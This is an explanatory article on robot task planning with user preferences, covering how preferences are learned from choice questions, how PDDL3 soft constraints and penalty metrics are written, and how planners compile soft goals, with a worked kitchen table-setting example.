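# Learning what a user wants by asking choice questions, and planning with it as soft constraints

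## Robot task planning and the preferences a goal leaves out

Robot task planning is the search for a sequence of high-level actions, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bowl, that takes the world from its present state to one that meets a goal. Motion planning, at a lower level, works out how the arm and wheels should move to carry out each action. Most household tasks can be done in many ways, and the user often strongly prefers some of them. A robot can learn these preferences by showing the user two ways of doing the task and asking which is better. It can then add the preferences to the planning problem as soft constraints, which are conditions that a plan should meet if possible but can violate for a penalty.

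### Setting a kitchen table

Suppose a robot has to set a kitchen table with a plate, a bowl and an apple. The cupboard holds a plate and a bowl, the drawer holds a second bowl, and the fridge holds an apple. All three are shut. The robot can use either bowl. The example adapts Set Table, a task in *Habitat 2.0* (2021) where a simulated robot fetches a bowl from a drawer and a fruit from a fridge.

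A task planner works with a list of true-or-false facts, such as in(bowl, drawer), holding(bowl) or is_closed(fridge), rather than with camera images or joint angles. A state assigns true or false to every fact on the list. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For instance, to pick up the bowl in the drawer, the robot must be within reach of the bowl and the drawer must be open; afterwards, the robot is holding the bowl. In *Habitat 2.0*, the robot needs an empty gripper to open or close anything, so it cannot shut the fridge while holding an apple.

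*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) writes a planning problem as ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the facts, A the actions, I the initial state and G the goal, which is a condition on the final state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Carrying it out produces a trajectory, the alternating sequence of states and actions s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before it is carried out and sₙ satisfies G.

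Here are two valid plans for the kitchen, with the walking left out.

- The tidy plan: open fridge, pick apple, place apple, close fridge, open cupboard, pick plate, place plate, close cupboard, open drawer, pick bowl, place bowl, close drawer.
- The quick plan: open cupboard, pick plate, place plate, pick bowl, place bowl, open fridge, pick apple, place apple.

| | Tidy plan | Quick plan |
|---|---|---|
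| Actions | 12 | 8 |
| Order of items | apple, plate, bowl | plate, bowl, apple |
| Doors opened (counting the drawer) | 3 | 2 |
| Doors open at the end | none | cupboard and fridge |

Someone who wants to snack while the robot works may prefer the tidy plan, and someone irritated by banging doors may prefer the quick one. The goal can't be used to rank the plans because it is only a yes-or-no test on the final state, and both pass. There are 72 ways to do the task properly, counting only differences in the order of the items, the choice of bowl and which of the opened doors end up shut (48 with the bowl from the drawer and 24 with the bowl from the cupboard).

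A longer goal would capture only some of these preferences. The designer could add "all doors closed", since that describes the last state. But no condition on the last state can express "fruit before dishes", because that state is the same whether the apple or the plate reached the table first. That preference requires a condition on the whole trajectory.

In practice, planners break the tie, usually by length. *Habitat 2.0* runs its planner once per task and keeps the shortest plan. In this kitchen, that could be the quick plan, which leaves the fridge open through dinner, even though nobody in the household asked for a short plan. Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits, in *Domain-Specific Preferences for Causal Reasoning and Planning* (2004), call a preference for short plans "domain-independent" because it ignores what the facts mean.

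### Required and desired conduct

Required conduct is what a plan must include to count as doing the task. Desired conduct is what the user would like the robot to do along the way, but would give up if the robot could not otherwise complete the task, such as setting a table.

When a condition cannot be met, a planner can still reach the goal if the condition is a preference, but not if it is a requirement. Son and Pontelli, in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (2005), give the example of a traveller who must get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If no taxi is available, the traveller drives. Had the taxi been a requirement, no plan would reach the goal and the traveller would stay at home. Similarly, suppose the fridge door in the kitchen will not latch. If "fridge closed" is part of the goal, the planner reports that the task is impossible and the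 robot does nothing. If it is only a preference, the robot sets the table and leaves the fridge ajar.

Whoever sets up a task decides which conditions are requirements and which are preferences, and people decide differently. The Set Table task in *Habitat 2.0* makes a closed fridge and drawer part of the goal, although the score for the full task checks only that each object lies within 15 cm of its target. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) used the same task and simulator in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, but treated the final state of the doors as a preference. Either choice is defensible, although food spoils in an open fridge. Narcomey and colleagues separate requirements from preferences because designers often know the requirements in advance and can fix them, while preferences vary between users and over time.

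Preconditions belong to neither category. A robot can't take a bowl from a closed drawer, whatever anyone wants. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of household planning by language models, similarly distinguishes world constraints, which limit what the robot can do, from user constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of doing it. In *HygieneRoboBench* (2026), too, the robot applies the user's priorities only to choose among plans that are already safe and feasible.

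Evidence from October 2026 suggests that a robot can complete nearly every task while mostly failing to follow the preferences stated in its instructions. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Each instruction stated both a task and a preference, such as keeping away from a certain object or picking up a mug by its handle. The strongest model completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion and 100% of those with a preference about how to perform a skill, but its satisfaction scores were 24.4% and 25.0%. These scores are averages in which each attempt earns 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 and a failed task earns 0, so they are not the percentage of attempts that fully satisfied the user.

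Further training on demonstrations raised the combined satisfaction score to about 82% in room layouts the model had seen in training. In unseen layouts the score was 28%, and the task success rate was only 37%. These results come from simulation, and the models do not search for plans in the way described above. Even so, designers can infer little from a high rate of task success about whether users will like the result.

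### Markov decision processes and scalar rewards

Much of the research on learning what people want describes the robot's problem in another way, as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution μ over starting states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), these four make up the decision-making environment. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The process also has a reward function r, which assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the robot looks for one with the highest expected total reward. The kitchen fits this description if every action always works and the reward is, say, 1 on reaching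 the goal and 0 at every other step.

That number is a scalar reward, a single figure for everything the designer cares about. *Habitat 2.0* uses a typical one to train a robot to pick up an object. The robot earns 20 points for success and 5 for grasping the object. It earns more as the gripper approaches the object and, once it holds the object, as the arm returns to its resting position. It loses points for the force of its collisions. Because success and gentleness go into one sum, a middling total could come from a clumsy success or a careful failure. A preference for closed doors would also go into this sum as a few more points. Narcomey and colleagues turned to planning because, they argue, such a function confounds required behavior with desired behavior.

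### Asking, inferring, encoding and planning

Narcomey and colleagues propose that the robot ask the user questions, infer preferences from the answers, encode them and plan with them. The robot first shows the user two trajectories that both complete the task, and the user picks one or answers that neither is better. If the user picks the tidy plan over the quick one, the robot has to work out whether the user wants fruit first, closed doors, or both, which the answer alone does not settle. Narcomey and colleagues accept this ambiguity because keeping the number of questions reasonable means each question has to cover several wishes at once.

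Counting the possible users shows roughly how much the robot learns from one answer. The two plans differ in the order of the items, the number of doors opened and whether the doors end up closed. On each point a user may prefer the tidy plan, prefer the quick plan or not care, which makes 27 possible users, including unlikely ones who prefer more doors opened. If the three points weigh the same and the user answers without error, 10 of the 27 would pick the tidy plan, 10 would pick the quick plan and 7 would call it a tie. A user who picks the tidy plan must therefore be one of 10 candidates. If the robot then compares the tidy plan with a copy in which the doors stay open, and the user chooses the closed doors, 6 candidates remain. Real people sometimes pick the option they like less, so a working system needs to assign probabilities to the candidates instead of eliminating them outright.

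Next, the robot has to express its best guess about the user's preferences in a form that a planner can use. Most task planners read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for facts, actions and goals. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) points out that these planners cannot use a preference directly, so someone must first convert it into predicates or constraints. PDDL3, the 2005 version, has soft constraints for this purpose, and the designer can set a penalty for violating each one.

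The planner then looks for a valid plan with the lowest total penalty. Say the user wants fruit first, doors closed at the end and as few doors opened as possible. This user would pick the tidy plan over the quick one, by two points to one, yet neither is what the user wants most. A better plan exists:

- Open fridge, pick apple, place apple, close fridge, open cupboard, pick plate, place plate, pick bowl, place bowl, close cupboard.

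The plan takes ten actions, puts the fruit first, and includes opening and shutting two doors. The robot never showed this plan to the user. It could build the plan because it had learned three separate wishes. A robot that only remembered the user's answer would keep repeating the tidy plan. The wishes would also apply in a kitchen where the fruit is in a cupboard, if the user feels the same way there.

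### Where the method comes from

The method joins two lines of research. The first is planning with preferences. Wellman and Doyle suggested in 1991 that goals are a crude basis for planning and that planners should work from preferences over outcomes. Languages for writing such preferences came mostly from about 2004, when Son and Pontelli first presented theirs and Delgrande and colleagues separated preferences about what to achieve from preferences about the order in which to achieve it. Gerevini and Long then added preferences to the planning language PDDL, and the 2006 International Planning Competition included a track for planners that could handle them, as Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith recount in *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (2011). Baier and McIlraith surveyed the field in *Planning with Preferences* (2008). The second line is reward learning from comparisons, in which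 a person compares pairs of trajectories and a program fits a reward function that explains the choices (*Reward Learning with Trees*, 2022). In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for preference-based reinforcement learning, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned policies from questions about pairs of trajectories. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. Mantik, Li and Porteous made an early connection between the two lines in 2022, with a way to learn one type of preference for a planner. Narcomey and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to learn several types at once from a user's choices between robot trajectories.

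## What a soft constraint is and how it is written

A soft constraint is a condition on a plan's trajectory that the user would like the plan to meet. The user would still accept a plan that broke the condition if meeting it would make the plan's cost too high or conflict with other goals and constraints. Narcomey and colleagues take this definition from *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* by Gerevini and Long (2005), who designed PDDL3.

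In PDDL3, the designer marks such a condition with the keyword `preference`. When the planner checks whether a plan is valid, it treats the condition as true, so breaking the condition never makes a plan invalid. The planner then ranks the valid plans by checking whether each trajectory meets the condition. If the designer marks "fridge closed" as a preference, a plan that leaves the fridge open ranks below an otherwise equal plan that leaves it closed.

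If a designer marked every part of the table-setting goal as a preference, a plan with no actions would be valid. Only the penalties would lead the planner to set the table.

### Six operators for describing a trajectory

PDDL3 adds operators that describe the whole sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, for wishes such as "fruit before dishes". In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, such as `(is_closed fridge)`, PDDL's notation for the fact is_closed(fridge). The last two columns apply each example to the tidy plan and the quick plan for the kitchen.

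| Operator | Holds if | Kitchen example | Tidy | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `at end φ` | φ is true in Sₙ | `(at end (is_closed fridge))`: the fridge is shut when the robot finishes | yes | no |
| `always φ` | φ is true in every state | `(always (is_closed drawer))`: the drawer stays shut throughout | no | yes |
| `sometime φ` | φ is true in at least one state | `(sometime (is_open drawer))`: the drawer is open at some point, so the user can take a napkin | yes | no |
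| `at-most-once φ` | φ is true for at most one unbroken run of states | `(at-most-once (is_open cupboard))`: the robot doesn't keep reopening the cupboard | yes | yes |
| `sometime-before φ ψ` | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | `(sometime-before (on plate table) (on apple table))`: the apple reaches the table before the plate | yes | no |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | `(sometime-after (holding apple) (is_closed fridge))`: the fridge is shut at some point after the robot takes the apple | yes | no |

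`always` includes the starting state, so no plan can satisfy `(always (on apple table))` if the apple starts in the fridge. `at-most-once` allows a condition to hold during at most one unbroken stretch of time. A plan in which the robot opens the cupboard once and leaves it open satisfies the example, but one in which it shuts the cupboard after taking the plate and reopens it for the bowl does not.

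With `sometime-before`, the later event comes first in the brackets. The apple must be on the table in a strictly earlier state than the plate. Every plan breaks this constraint if the plate starts on the table, because there is no earlier state, but a plan that never puts the plate there meets it. `sometime-after` is looser, since ψ can hold in the same state as φ. A robot that shuts the fridge after taking the apple, then reopens it for milk and leaves it open, satisfies the `sometime-after` example but not the `at end` one.

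A formula can easily fail to match the user's wish. In an online guide to PDDL, Green and Dolejsi use `(sometime-after (at lorry1 london) (at lorry1 glasgow))` to express a preference that a lorry visit London before Glasgow. Under the official semantics, a lorry that never leaves Glasgow satisfies this formula, because it only constrains lorries that visit London. The formula `(sometime-before (at lorry1 glasgow) (at lorry1 london))` would express the preference correctly, as long as the lorry doesn't start in Glasgow.

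English can also be too vague to translate directly. In one example from Narcomey and colleagues, the robot should put fruit on the table before fetching the remaining dishware. "Fetching" could mean picking the plate up or setting it down. Suppose the robot lifts the plate onto the counter, puts the apple on the table, and then puts the plate there too. This violates the wish if "fetching" means picking up, but satisfies it if "fetching" means setting down. The designer has to choose between `(holding plate)` and `(on plate table)`.

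Gerevini and Long also include operators for deadlines, such as `within`, but they don't allow one operator inside another. The operators describe states, not actions, so the designer couldn't directly express a wish about how the robot closes the drawer, for instance. The state would need a fact that records whether the robot pushed it gently.

### A worked example

Here is the kitchen task with one goal, three named soft constraints and a plan metric. The type `dish` covers the plate and both bowls, and `door` covers the fridge, the cupboard and the drawer.

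```
(:goal (and (on apple table)
            (on plate table)
            (exists (?b - bowl) (on ?b table))))

(:constraints (and
  (preference fruit-first
    (sometime-before (exists (?x - dish) (on ?x table))
                     (on apple table)))
  (preference doors-shut
    (at end (forall (?d - door) (is_closed ?d))))
  (preference drawer-untouched
    (always (is_closed drawer)))))

(:metric minimize
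  (+ (total-time)
     (* 6 (is-violated fruit-first))
     (* 4 (is-violated doors-shut))
     (* 3 (is-violated drawer-untouched))))
```

The expression `(is-violated fruit-first)` is the number of soft constraints named `fruit-first` that the plan breaks, which here is 0 or 1. If each action takes one minute, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

| | Tidy plan | Quick plan |
|---|---|---|
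| Time | 12 | 8 |
| Fruit first (6) | 0 | 6 |
| Doors shut (4) | 0 | 4 |
| Drawer untouched (3) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 18 |

The tidy ten-action plan beats the other two, with a score of 10. It serves the fruit first, takes both dishes from the cupboard and shuts everything.

Each penalty represents the extra time the user would accept to satisfy a preference, so a penalty of 6 for `fruit-first` means up to six extra minutes to have the fruit served first. If the designer doubled the weight on time, the quick plan would beat the tidy one, with a total of 26 against 27, even though the user's preferences about fruit and doors had not changed.

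The best plan can break every soft constraint. In an example from Gerevini and Long, someone has to finish three jobs. They would also like to finish reviewing a paper and to take a coffee break, preferably when everyone else does. The metric adds 5 for each hour of work, 4 for not taking a break with everyone else, 2 for taking no break at all and 1 for leaving the review unfinished.

- Four hours, with no break and no review, scores 27.
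- Six hours, with the review and a solitary break, scores 34.
- Eight hours, with the review and a sociable break, scores 40.

The four-hour plan wins because the three penalties total only 7, less than the 10 that two hours add. This partly matches the person's wish to get home at a reasonable time, even if that meant skipping the review or the sociable break. But the metric adds 5 for every hour from the first, so it doesn't set a point after which going home is unreasonably late.

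### What counts as one violation

The position of a single word can change the number of violations. Gerevini and Long illustrate this with tourists who should each visit Paris at some point:

```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist) (sometime (at ?x Paris))))

(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

The first version has one soft constraint, "every tourist visits Paris", which a plan violates once whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. The second has a separate soft constraint for each tourist, all with the same name, so if five tourists miss Paris there are five violations.

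Where the `forall` goes can affect what a robot does. In the kitchen fragment, `doors-shut` has the `forall` inside, so it is a single constraint about all the doors. Suppose the fridge latch breaks and the fridge won't stay closed. Every plan now violates `doors-shut`, so the best plan leaves the cupboard open too, because shutting it would take a minute without reducing the penalty. If the designer moves the `forall` outside, each open door adds a penalty of 4, and the best plan shuts the cupboard. Most people would probably want the second version, but "I'd like the doors closed" could mean either.

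The metric automatically includes an unnamed soft constraint with a weight of 1, equivalent to one minute in the kitchen example. If the designer names a constraint but forgets to add it to the metric, breaking it carries no penalty.

A designer can also put a soft constraint in the precondition of an action. A plan then incurs the penalty every time it uses the action without meeting the condition. For example, "place" could have a soft precondition that the fridge is closed. The tidy plan would violate this once, when the robot serves the apple, because the robot can't shut the fridge with its gripper full. A plan that serves the apple first and leaves the fridge open while serving the plate and the bowl would violate it three times. Both plans would violate `(always (is_closed fridge))` only once.

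This repeated count is a rough substitute for a measure of how badly a plan breaks a constraint, which PDDL3 lacks. Gerevini and Long consider only whether the plan satisfies the constraint, so for `always`, a fridge that is open for a minute is as bad as one that is open all through dinner. They suggest degrees of violation as a future extension, such as how long an `always` condition fails or the delay past a deadline.

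Designers can get around this by building a graded scale by hand from several overlapping constraints. Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe a problem from the 2006 planning competition in which trucks buy goods at markets and store them in a depot. The depot can hold up to four levels of each type of goods, and more is better. Three constraints, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8, apply to each type. All three are violated if the depot has none of that type, for a total penalty of 30. Only the first is violated at one level, only the second at two, and only the third at three. At four levels there is no penalty.

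### When soft constraints conflict

The definition allows soft constraints to conflict. Suppose the user wants the drawer left alone but also wants the blue bowl, which is in the drawer. If both wishes are soft, the planner can break either one. With a penalty of 3 for opening the drawer and 2 for using another bowl, it takes a bowl from the cupboard, and the user can see why from the metric.

Conflicts can also depend on the situation. In the competition problem, two of the soft constraints say that the stock of goods3 and goods4 should never exceed the stock of goods5. Gerevini and Long point out that if the markets sell only two levels of goods5, these constraints conflict with the wish to store as much as possible. Storing levels three and four of goods4 would remove a penalty of 10 but add two penalties of 13, so on these figures the best plan stops at level two. A designer who wrote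 the constraints without knowing the market stocks might not have foreseen the conflict.

### Wishes that are almost requirements

Some wishes are so strong that they are hard to distinguish from requirements. Suppose a baby is asleep next to the drawer and the user wants the robot to leave it shut almost whatever happens. A penalty of 3 is clearly too low. A penalty of 100 would be enough in this kitchen, where no sensible plan takes 90 minutes, but it might not be for a longer job. Gerevini and Long note that a constraint always outranks a cost such as time only if its penalty is higher than the largest possible cost, which the designer may be unable to work out.

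They suggest putting a ceiling on the cost of time instead. If C is the constraint and T is the total time, the planner minimises

(1 if the plan breaks C, otherwise 0) + (1 − 1/T).

The second part is less than 1, however long the plan takes. A 12-minute plan that keeps the drawer shut scores about 0.92, and an 8-minute plan that opens it scores 1.875. Time therefore affects the ranking only between plans that both satisfy C or both violate it.

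However, the formula depends on the units. It works if every plan lasts at least one unit of time, but it can fail if the designer measures time in hours. In hours, the 12-minute plan scores 1 − 5 = −4, and the 8-minute plan that wakes the baby wins with a lower score of 1 + 1 − 7.5 = −5.5.

Even with the right units, the wish is still a soft constraint. If the only bowls are in the drawer, the planner will return a plan in which the robot opens the drawer. The designer can choose between a soft and a hard constraint by deciding what the robot should do if it can't meet the condition. The condition is soft, however large the penalty, if the robot should go ahead anyway, and hard if it should stop and do nothing. In PDDL3, the designer can make a soft condition hard by deleting the `preference` label and leaving the condition as it is.

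### Requirements that people drop

Conversely, a requirement can turn out to be negotiable. A user might insist that all the doors must be shut, then say an open fridge is fine for tonight when its latch breaks. By the definition, the condition was soft all along because the user was prepared to give it up, though nobody had asked and the user may not have known.

In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) found several cases of this kind. They interviewed eight travellers about recent trips and watched them try two AI planning tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor, in the summer of 2024. They also interviewed nine travel agents. One traveller changed her dates, which look like a fixed constraint, to catch the whale-watching season. Another wanted to watch the sunset in a park, and this wish came to limit when he could do everything else. One agent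 described clients who wanted to visit the Maldives but had only four days, which was impossible given the journey, so they had to give up at least one of those two conditions.

Some travellers discovered certain preferences only while planning. One saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places in Japan where the autumn colours would still be visible. Others didn't notice that their requests conflicted. One asked to stay in the north of an unfamiliar destination and to see a waterfall, which was in the south. Gemini put the waterfall in the plan without mentioning the problem. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the travel agents, who questioned requests that wouldn't work and suggested alternatives.

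These examples suggest that people don't always start with separate, settled lists of requirements and wishes. The study can't show how common this is, because its sample was small and drawn from people the researchers could easily reach, and the interviews treated constraints and preferences together without measuring how often one became the other. Travellers also have more reason to change their minds than someone waiting for a bowl, because they have more money at stake and more to find out along the way.

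Sun and colleagues propose that planning tools let people mark each requirement as strict, negotiable or exploratory, and change the mark as the plan develops. PDDL3 can express a strict requirement as a hard constraint and a negotiable one as a soft constraint with a penalty, but it has no equivalent for an exploratory one, where the person is still finding out whether it matters. Narcomey and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the user's preferences stay the same over time and that the robot's questions don't affect them. This assumption is more plausible for a few minutes of questions about a kitchen than for several weeks of planning a holiday.

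### Rankings instead of penalties

Someone has to choose the numbers in a plan metric. A user may be sure that fruit first matters more than closed doors but have no idea whether it matters 1.5 times as much. Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative approach but chose numbers as a simple first attempt. They were designing a competition language, and they point out that a metric gives the organisers an unambiguous way to rank plans. That is a good reason to score planners with numbers, but it has little to do with what users can easily express.

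In Son and Pontelli's language, the user writes "basic desires" and ranks them by importance. Basic desires are conditions on a trajectory, much like those in PDDL3, but they can also mention actions and nest one operator inside another. To compare two plans, the planner goes down the list to the first desire that only one of them satisfies, and prefers that plan. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

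Their example is someone travelling to school who cares about time and cost. A taxi is fastest and walking is cheapest, so no plan is best on both. When in a hurry, the traveller ranks time above cost and takes the taxi. With time to spare, the same traveller reverses the ranking and walks. Neither ranking requires the traveller to say how much money a minute is worth.

A ranking can give a different result from penalties. Suppose the user ranks fruit first, then closed doors, then leaving the drawer alone, and consider two plans of ten actions each:

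- Plan A serves the dishes before the apple, shuts every door and never touches the drawer.
- Plan B serves the apple first, but takes the bowl from the drawer and leaves the cupboard and the drawer open.

With the penalties from the fragment, plan A scores 16 and plan B scores 17, so plan A wins because the two lesser wishes together outweigh the main one. With the ranking, plan B wins because it satisfies the top wish and the planner never checks the others. It would win even if it broke twenty lesser wishes. The ranking suits a user with one overriding concern, but most people's preferences about fruit are probably not that strong.

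If the user doesn't want to rank the wishes, Son and Pontelli provide operators that combine them without an order. One such operator counts a plan as better than another only if it is better on every wish, which often leaves plans incomparable. Suppose the only wishes are to put fruit first and to keep the drawer closed. The tidy plan puts fruit first but opens the drawer, and the quick plan does neither, so neither plan is better. In the trip to school, no plan beats any other when time and cost are combined this way, so the planner can return any of them.

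The user could avoid this by ranking combinations, with both wishes met first, then either one, then neither. Son and Pontelli acknowledge that this list can grow exponentially with the number of preferences, but they expect that users will usually have an order for at least some of their wishes, which would keep the list manageable.

*Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith) builds on this language and tries to remove the incomparability. The user ranks the alternatives within each wish and gives each one a level of satisfaction. The levels can be numbers from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) or words such as "best", "good", "indifferent", "bad" and "worst". In the paper's example, Claire wants dinner and gives pizza 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. These levels show that she strongly prefers pizza and doesn't much mind which of the others she gets, which a plain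 ranking couldn't show.

Claire also has a wish about effort and waiting. Takeaway scores 0, cooking with ingredients she already has scores 0.2, a restaurant scores 0.7 and cooking after a trip to the shop scores 0.9. If she makes crêpes from what is in the kitchen, the plan scores 0.5 for food and 0.2 for effort. She then chooses how to combine the two scores. The plan gets the worse score, 0.5, if she wants both wishes satisfied, or the better score, 0.2, if she'd be happy with either. Bienvenu and colleagues also offer a lexicographic order and, for numerical levels, a sum. Under each of these rules, for any two plans, either one is better or they tie.

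The user still has to make the scales for different wishes match, which is part of the work that a plan metric requires. Taking the worse of 0.5 for food and 0.2 for effort makes sense only if a 0.5 for food is about as disappointing as a 0.5 for effort. Words are easier to assign than numbers, but "bad" still needs to mean roughly the same thing for both wishes. The lexicographic rule avoids this problem but lets the top wish override everything else.

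Bienvenu and colleagues argue that levels are much easier to get from users than the numerical penalties of PDDL3. This is plausible, but their experiments measured how much their planner had to search, and they acknowledge that no usability study had checked whether their ways of combining wishes are useful to people.

Choice questions ask less of the user than any of these languages, but each answer also reveals less. Say the user picks the tidy plan over the quick one, and the robot knows that each minute costs 1. The tidy plan costs 12 plus the penalty for opening the drawer, and the quick plan costs 8 plus the penalties for serving the dishes first and leaving doors open. If the user always picks the cheaper plan, the answer shows that

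penalty(fruit-first) + penalty(doors-shut) > penalty(drawer-untouched) + 4.

The penalties of 6, 4 and 3 in the fragment fit this, but so do 0, 8 and 3, which would describe someone who doesn't care about the fruit.

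## How a planner handles soft constraints

Once every soft constraint has a penalty, the planner has to find the valid plan with the lowest total cost. To do this, it must work out which constraints are worth satisfying and how to satisfy them at low cost. Researchers first built specialised planners for this, but Keyder and Geffner showed in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009) that an ordinary planner is enough. They use a kind of rewriting called compilation to turn the problem into one with only hard goals and action costs, which many planners already handle.

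### Collecting and forgoing

The method covers soft goals, which are soft constraints on the final state, such as "fridge shut". For each soft goal p, the compilation adds a dummy hard goal p′ that is false at the start. It also adds some new actions:

- `end` is free. After it, the robot's ordinary actions, such as opening and picking, are no longer available.
- `collect(p)` is free and makes p′ true. The planner can use it only after `end`, and only if p is true.
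- `forgo(p)` also makes p′ true, but it costs as much as the penalty for p. The planner can use it only after `end`, and only if p is false.

The planner must make every p′ true, so a plan for the compiled problem is a plan for the original problem, then `end`, then one `collect` or `forgo` for each soft goal. The extra actions are bookkeeping, and the robot skips them when it carries out the plan. Without `end`, the planner could collect "fridge shut" before the robot touched the fridge, and then leave the door open.

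Suppose every ordinary action in the kitchen costs 1 and a napkin is on the worktop. The user would like the fridge shut at the end (penalty 4), the cupboard shut (3) and the napkin on the table (1).

| Plan | Ordinary actions | Collect | Forgo | Compiled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick plan | 8 | nothing | fridge, cupboard, napkin (8) | 16 |
| Ten-action plan | 10 | fridge, cupboard | napkin (1) | 11 |
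| Ten-action plan plus napkin | 12 | fridge, cupboard, napkin | nothing | 12 |

A planner that simply minimises cost returns the ten-action plan. It leaves the napkin on the worktop because fetching it would take two actions and avoid a penalty of only 1.

The proof that this always works is short. Let c(π) be the cost of the ordinary actions in a plan π, W(π) the total worth of the soft goals that π satisfies, and W the worth of all the soft goals together. Keyder and Geffner define the utility of the plan as

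u(π) = W(π) − c(π).

The compiled plan π′ pays for the ordinary actions and for every soft goal that π misses, so

c(π′) = c(π) + (W − W(π)) = W − u(π).

W is the same for every plan, so a plan with higher utility has a lower compiled cost, and the best plan for one problem gives the best plan for the other. In the kitchen example, W is 8, so the three plans, with utilities of −8, −3 and −4, have compiled costs of 16, 11 and 12.

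A soft goal can also be a formula, such as "all the doors are shut". The compilation then adds a free action that makes a new fact true if the formula holds in the final state, and uses that fact as the soft goal. The designer penalises a condition by rewarding its negation.

### Tests against specialised planners

Keyder and Geffner compiled the 180 problems from the soft-goal track of the 2008 planning competition and ran standard planners on them under the competition's limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, HSP*₀ was the strongest standard one and solved 78 of the compiled problems, while Gamer, the specialised planner that had won the track, solved 71 of the originals.

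Part of this gap comes from the planners rather than the compilation. The specialised version of HSP* solved only 49 problems. It handled soft goals crudely, planning for roughly every subset of them, and Keyder and Geffner attribute the improvement with the compilation to avoiding this and to a change of search algorithm. Another planner, Mips-XXL, did slightly worse with the compilation, solving 50 problems instead of 55.

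The difference was much larger among planners that look for a good plan without proving it is the best. LAMA, a standard planner, found the best plan in 97 of 110 compiled problems according to the table of results, or 98 according to the text. The best specialised planner did so in 34. A tie counted for both planners.

Benton, Do and Kambhampati had earlier found the opposite, with a specialised planner beating a standard one on compiled problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to the standard planner's poor estimate of future costs, which led it to forgo every soft goal, and to a compilation that didn't fix the order of the final `collect` and `forgo` actions. With ten soft goals, the planner can arrange these actions in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same cost. Keyder and Geffner fix one order in advance so that the planner doesn't waste time on the rest.

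### Remembering what happened along the way

To handle a soft constraint on the whole trajectory, such as "fruit first", the planner has to keep a record as it builds the plan.

A planner can keep the record with an automaton, a small machine that reads the states one by one and stores only what matters for the constraint. An automaton for "fruit first" needs three positions: nothing has arrived yet, the apple arrived first, or a dish arrived before the apple. In *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning* (2018), Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel represent each automaton's position as an extra variable in the planning problem, which every action updates. A final `penalize` action then adds the penalty for each automaton that ends in a bad position. They show that splitting `penalize` into simpler actions with fixed costs gives essentially the same actions as Keyder and Geffner's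 `end`, `collect` and `forgo`.

*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) uses at most two extra facts per constraint instead of an automaton. One is a "violated" flag, which determines whether the planner can take the "collect" action at the end of the plan or must take the "forgo" action. The flag works differently for each PDDL3 operator.

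| Operator | Flag at the start | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `always φ` | off | An action that makes φ false turns it on for good |
| `sometime φ` | on | An action that makes φ true turns it off |
| `sometime-before φ ψ` | off | An action that makes φ true turns it on, unless ψ was true earlier |
| `at-most-once φ` | off | An action that makes φ true for a second time turns it on |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | off, unless φ holds without ψ | A state with φ but not ψ turns it on, and ψ turns it off again |

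For `sometime-before` and `at-most-once`, the compilation needs the other extra fact to record what has already been true. In the kitchen, placing the apple switches on "apple seen", and placing a dish switches on "violated" if "apple seen" is still off. Opening the fridge doesn't affect "fruit first", so the compilation leaves that action unchanged. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, add the same updates to every action.

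Percassi and Gerevini tested their compilation on 100 problems from the 2006 competition. A planner's score on each problem was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, so the maximum total was 100. The best standard planner scored 78.5, and LPRPG-P, a specialised planner, scored 69.8. But in TPP, the set of problems with trucks, markets and a depot, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20 and no standard planner scored above 9.7. Percassi and Gerevini attribute this to the large number of soft goals in TPP, which they compile using Keyder and Geffner's method. They cite a 2017 paper, co-authored by Geffner, that had already found that this method sometimes slows planning. The compilation always ranks plans correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that a planner will find the best one in time.

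Wright and colleagues also measured how many soft constraints the planner satisfied with and without penalties. In one set of storage problems, the plans met 99.9% of the constraints with penalties and 48.4% by accident without them. In a set about planetary rovers, the figures were 47% and 20%. These averages cover only the problems the planner solved.

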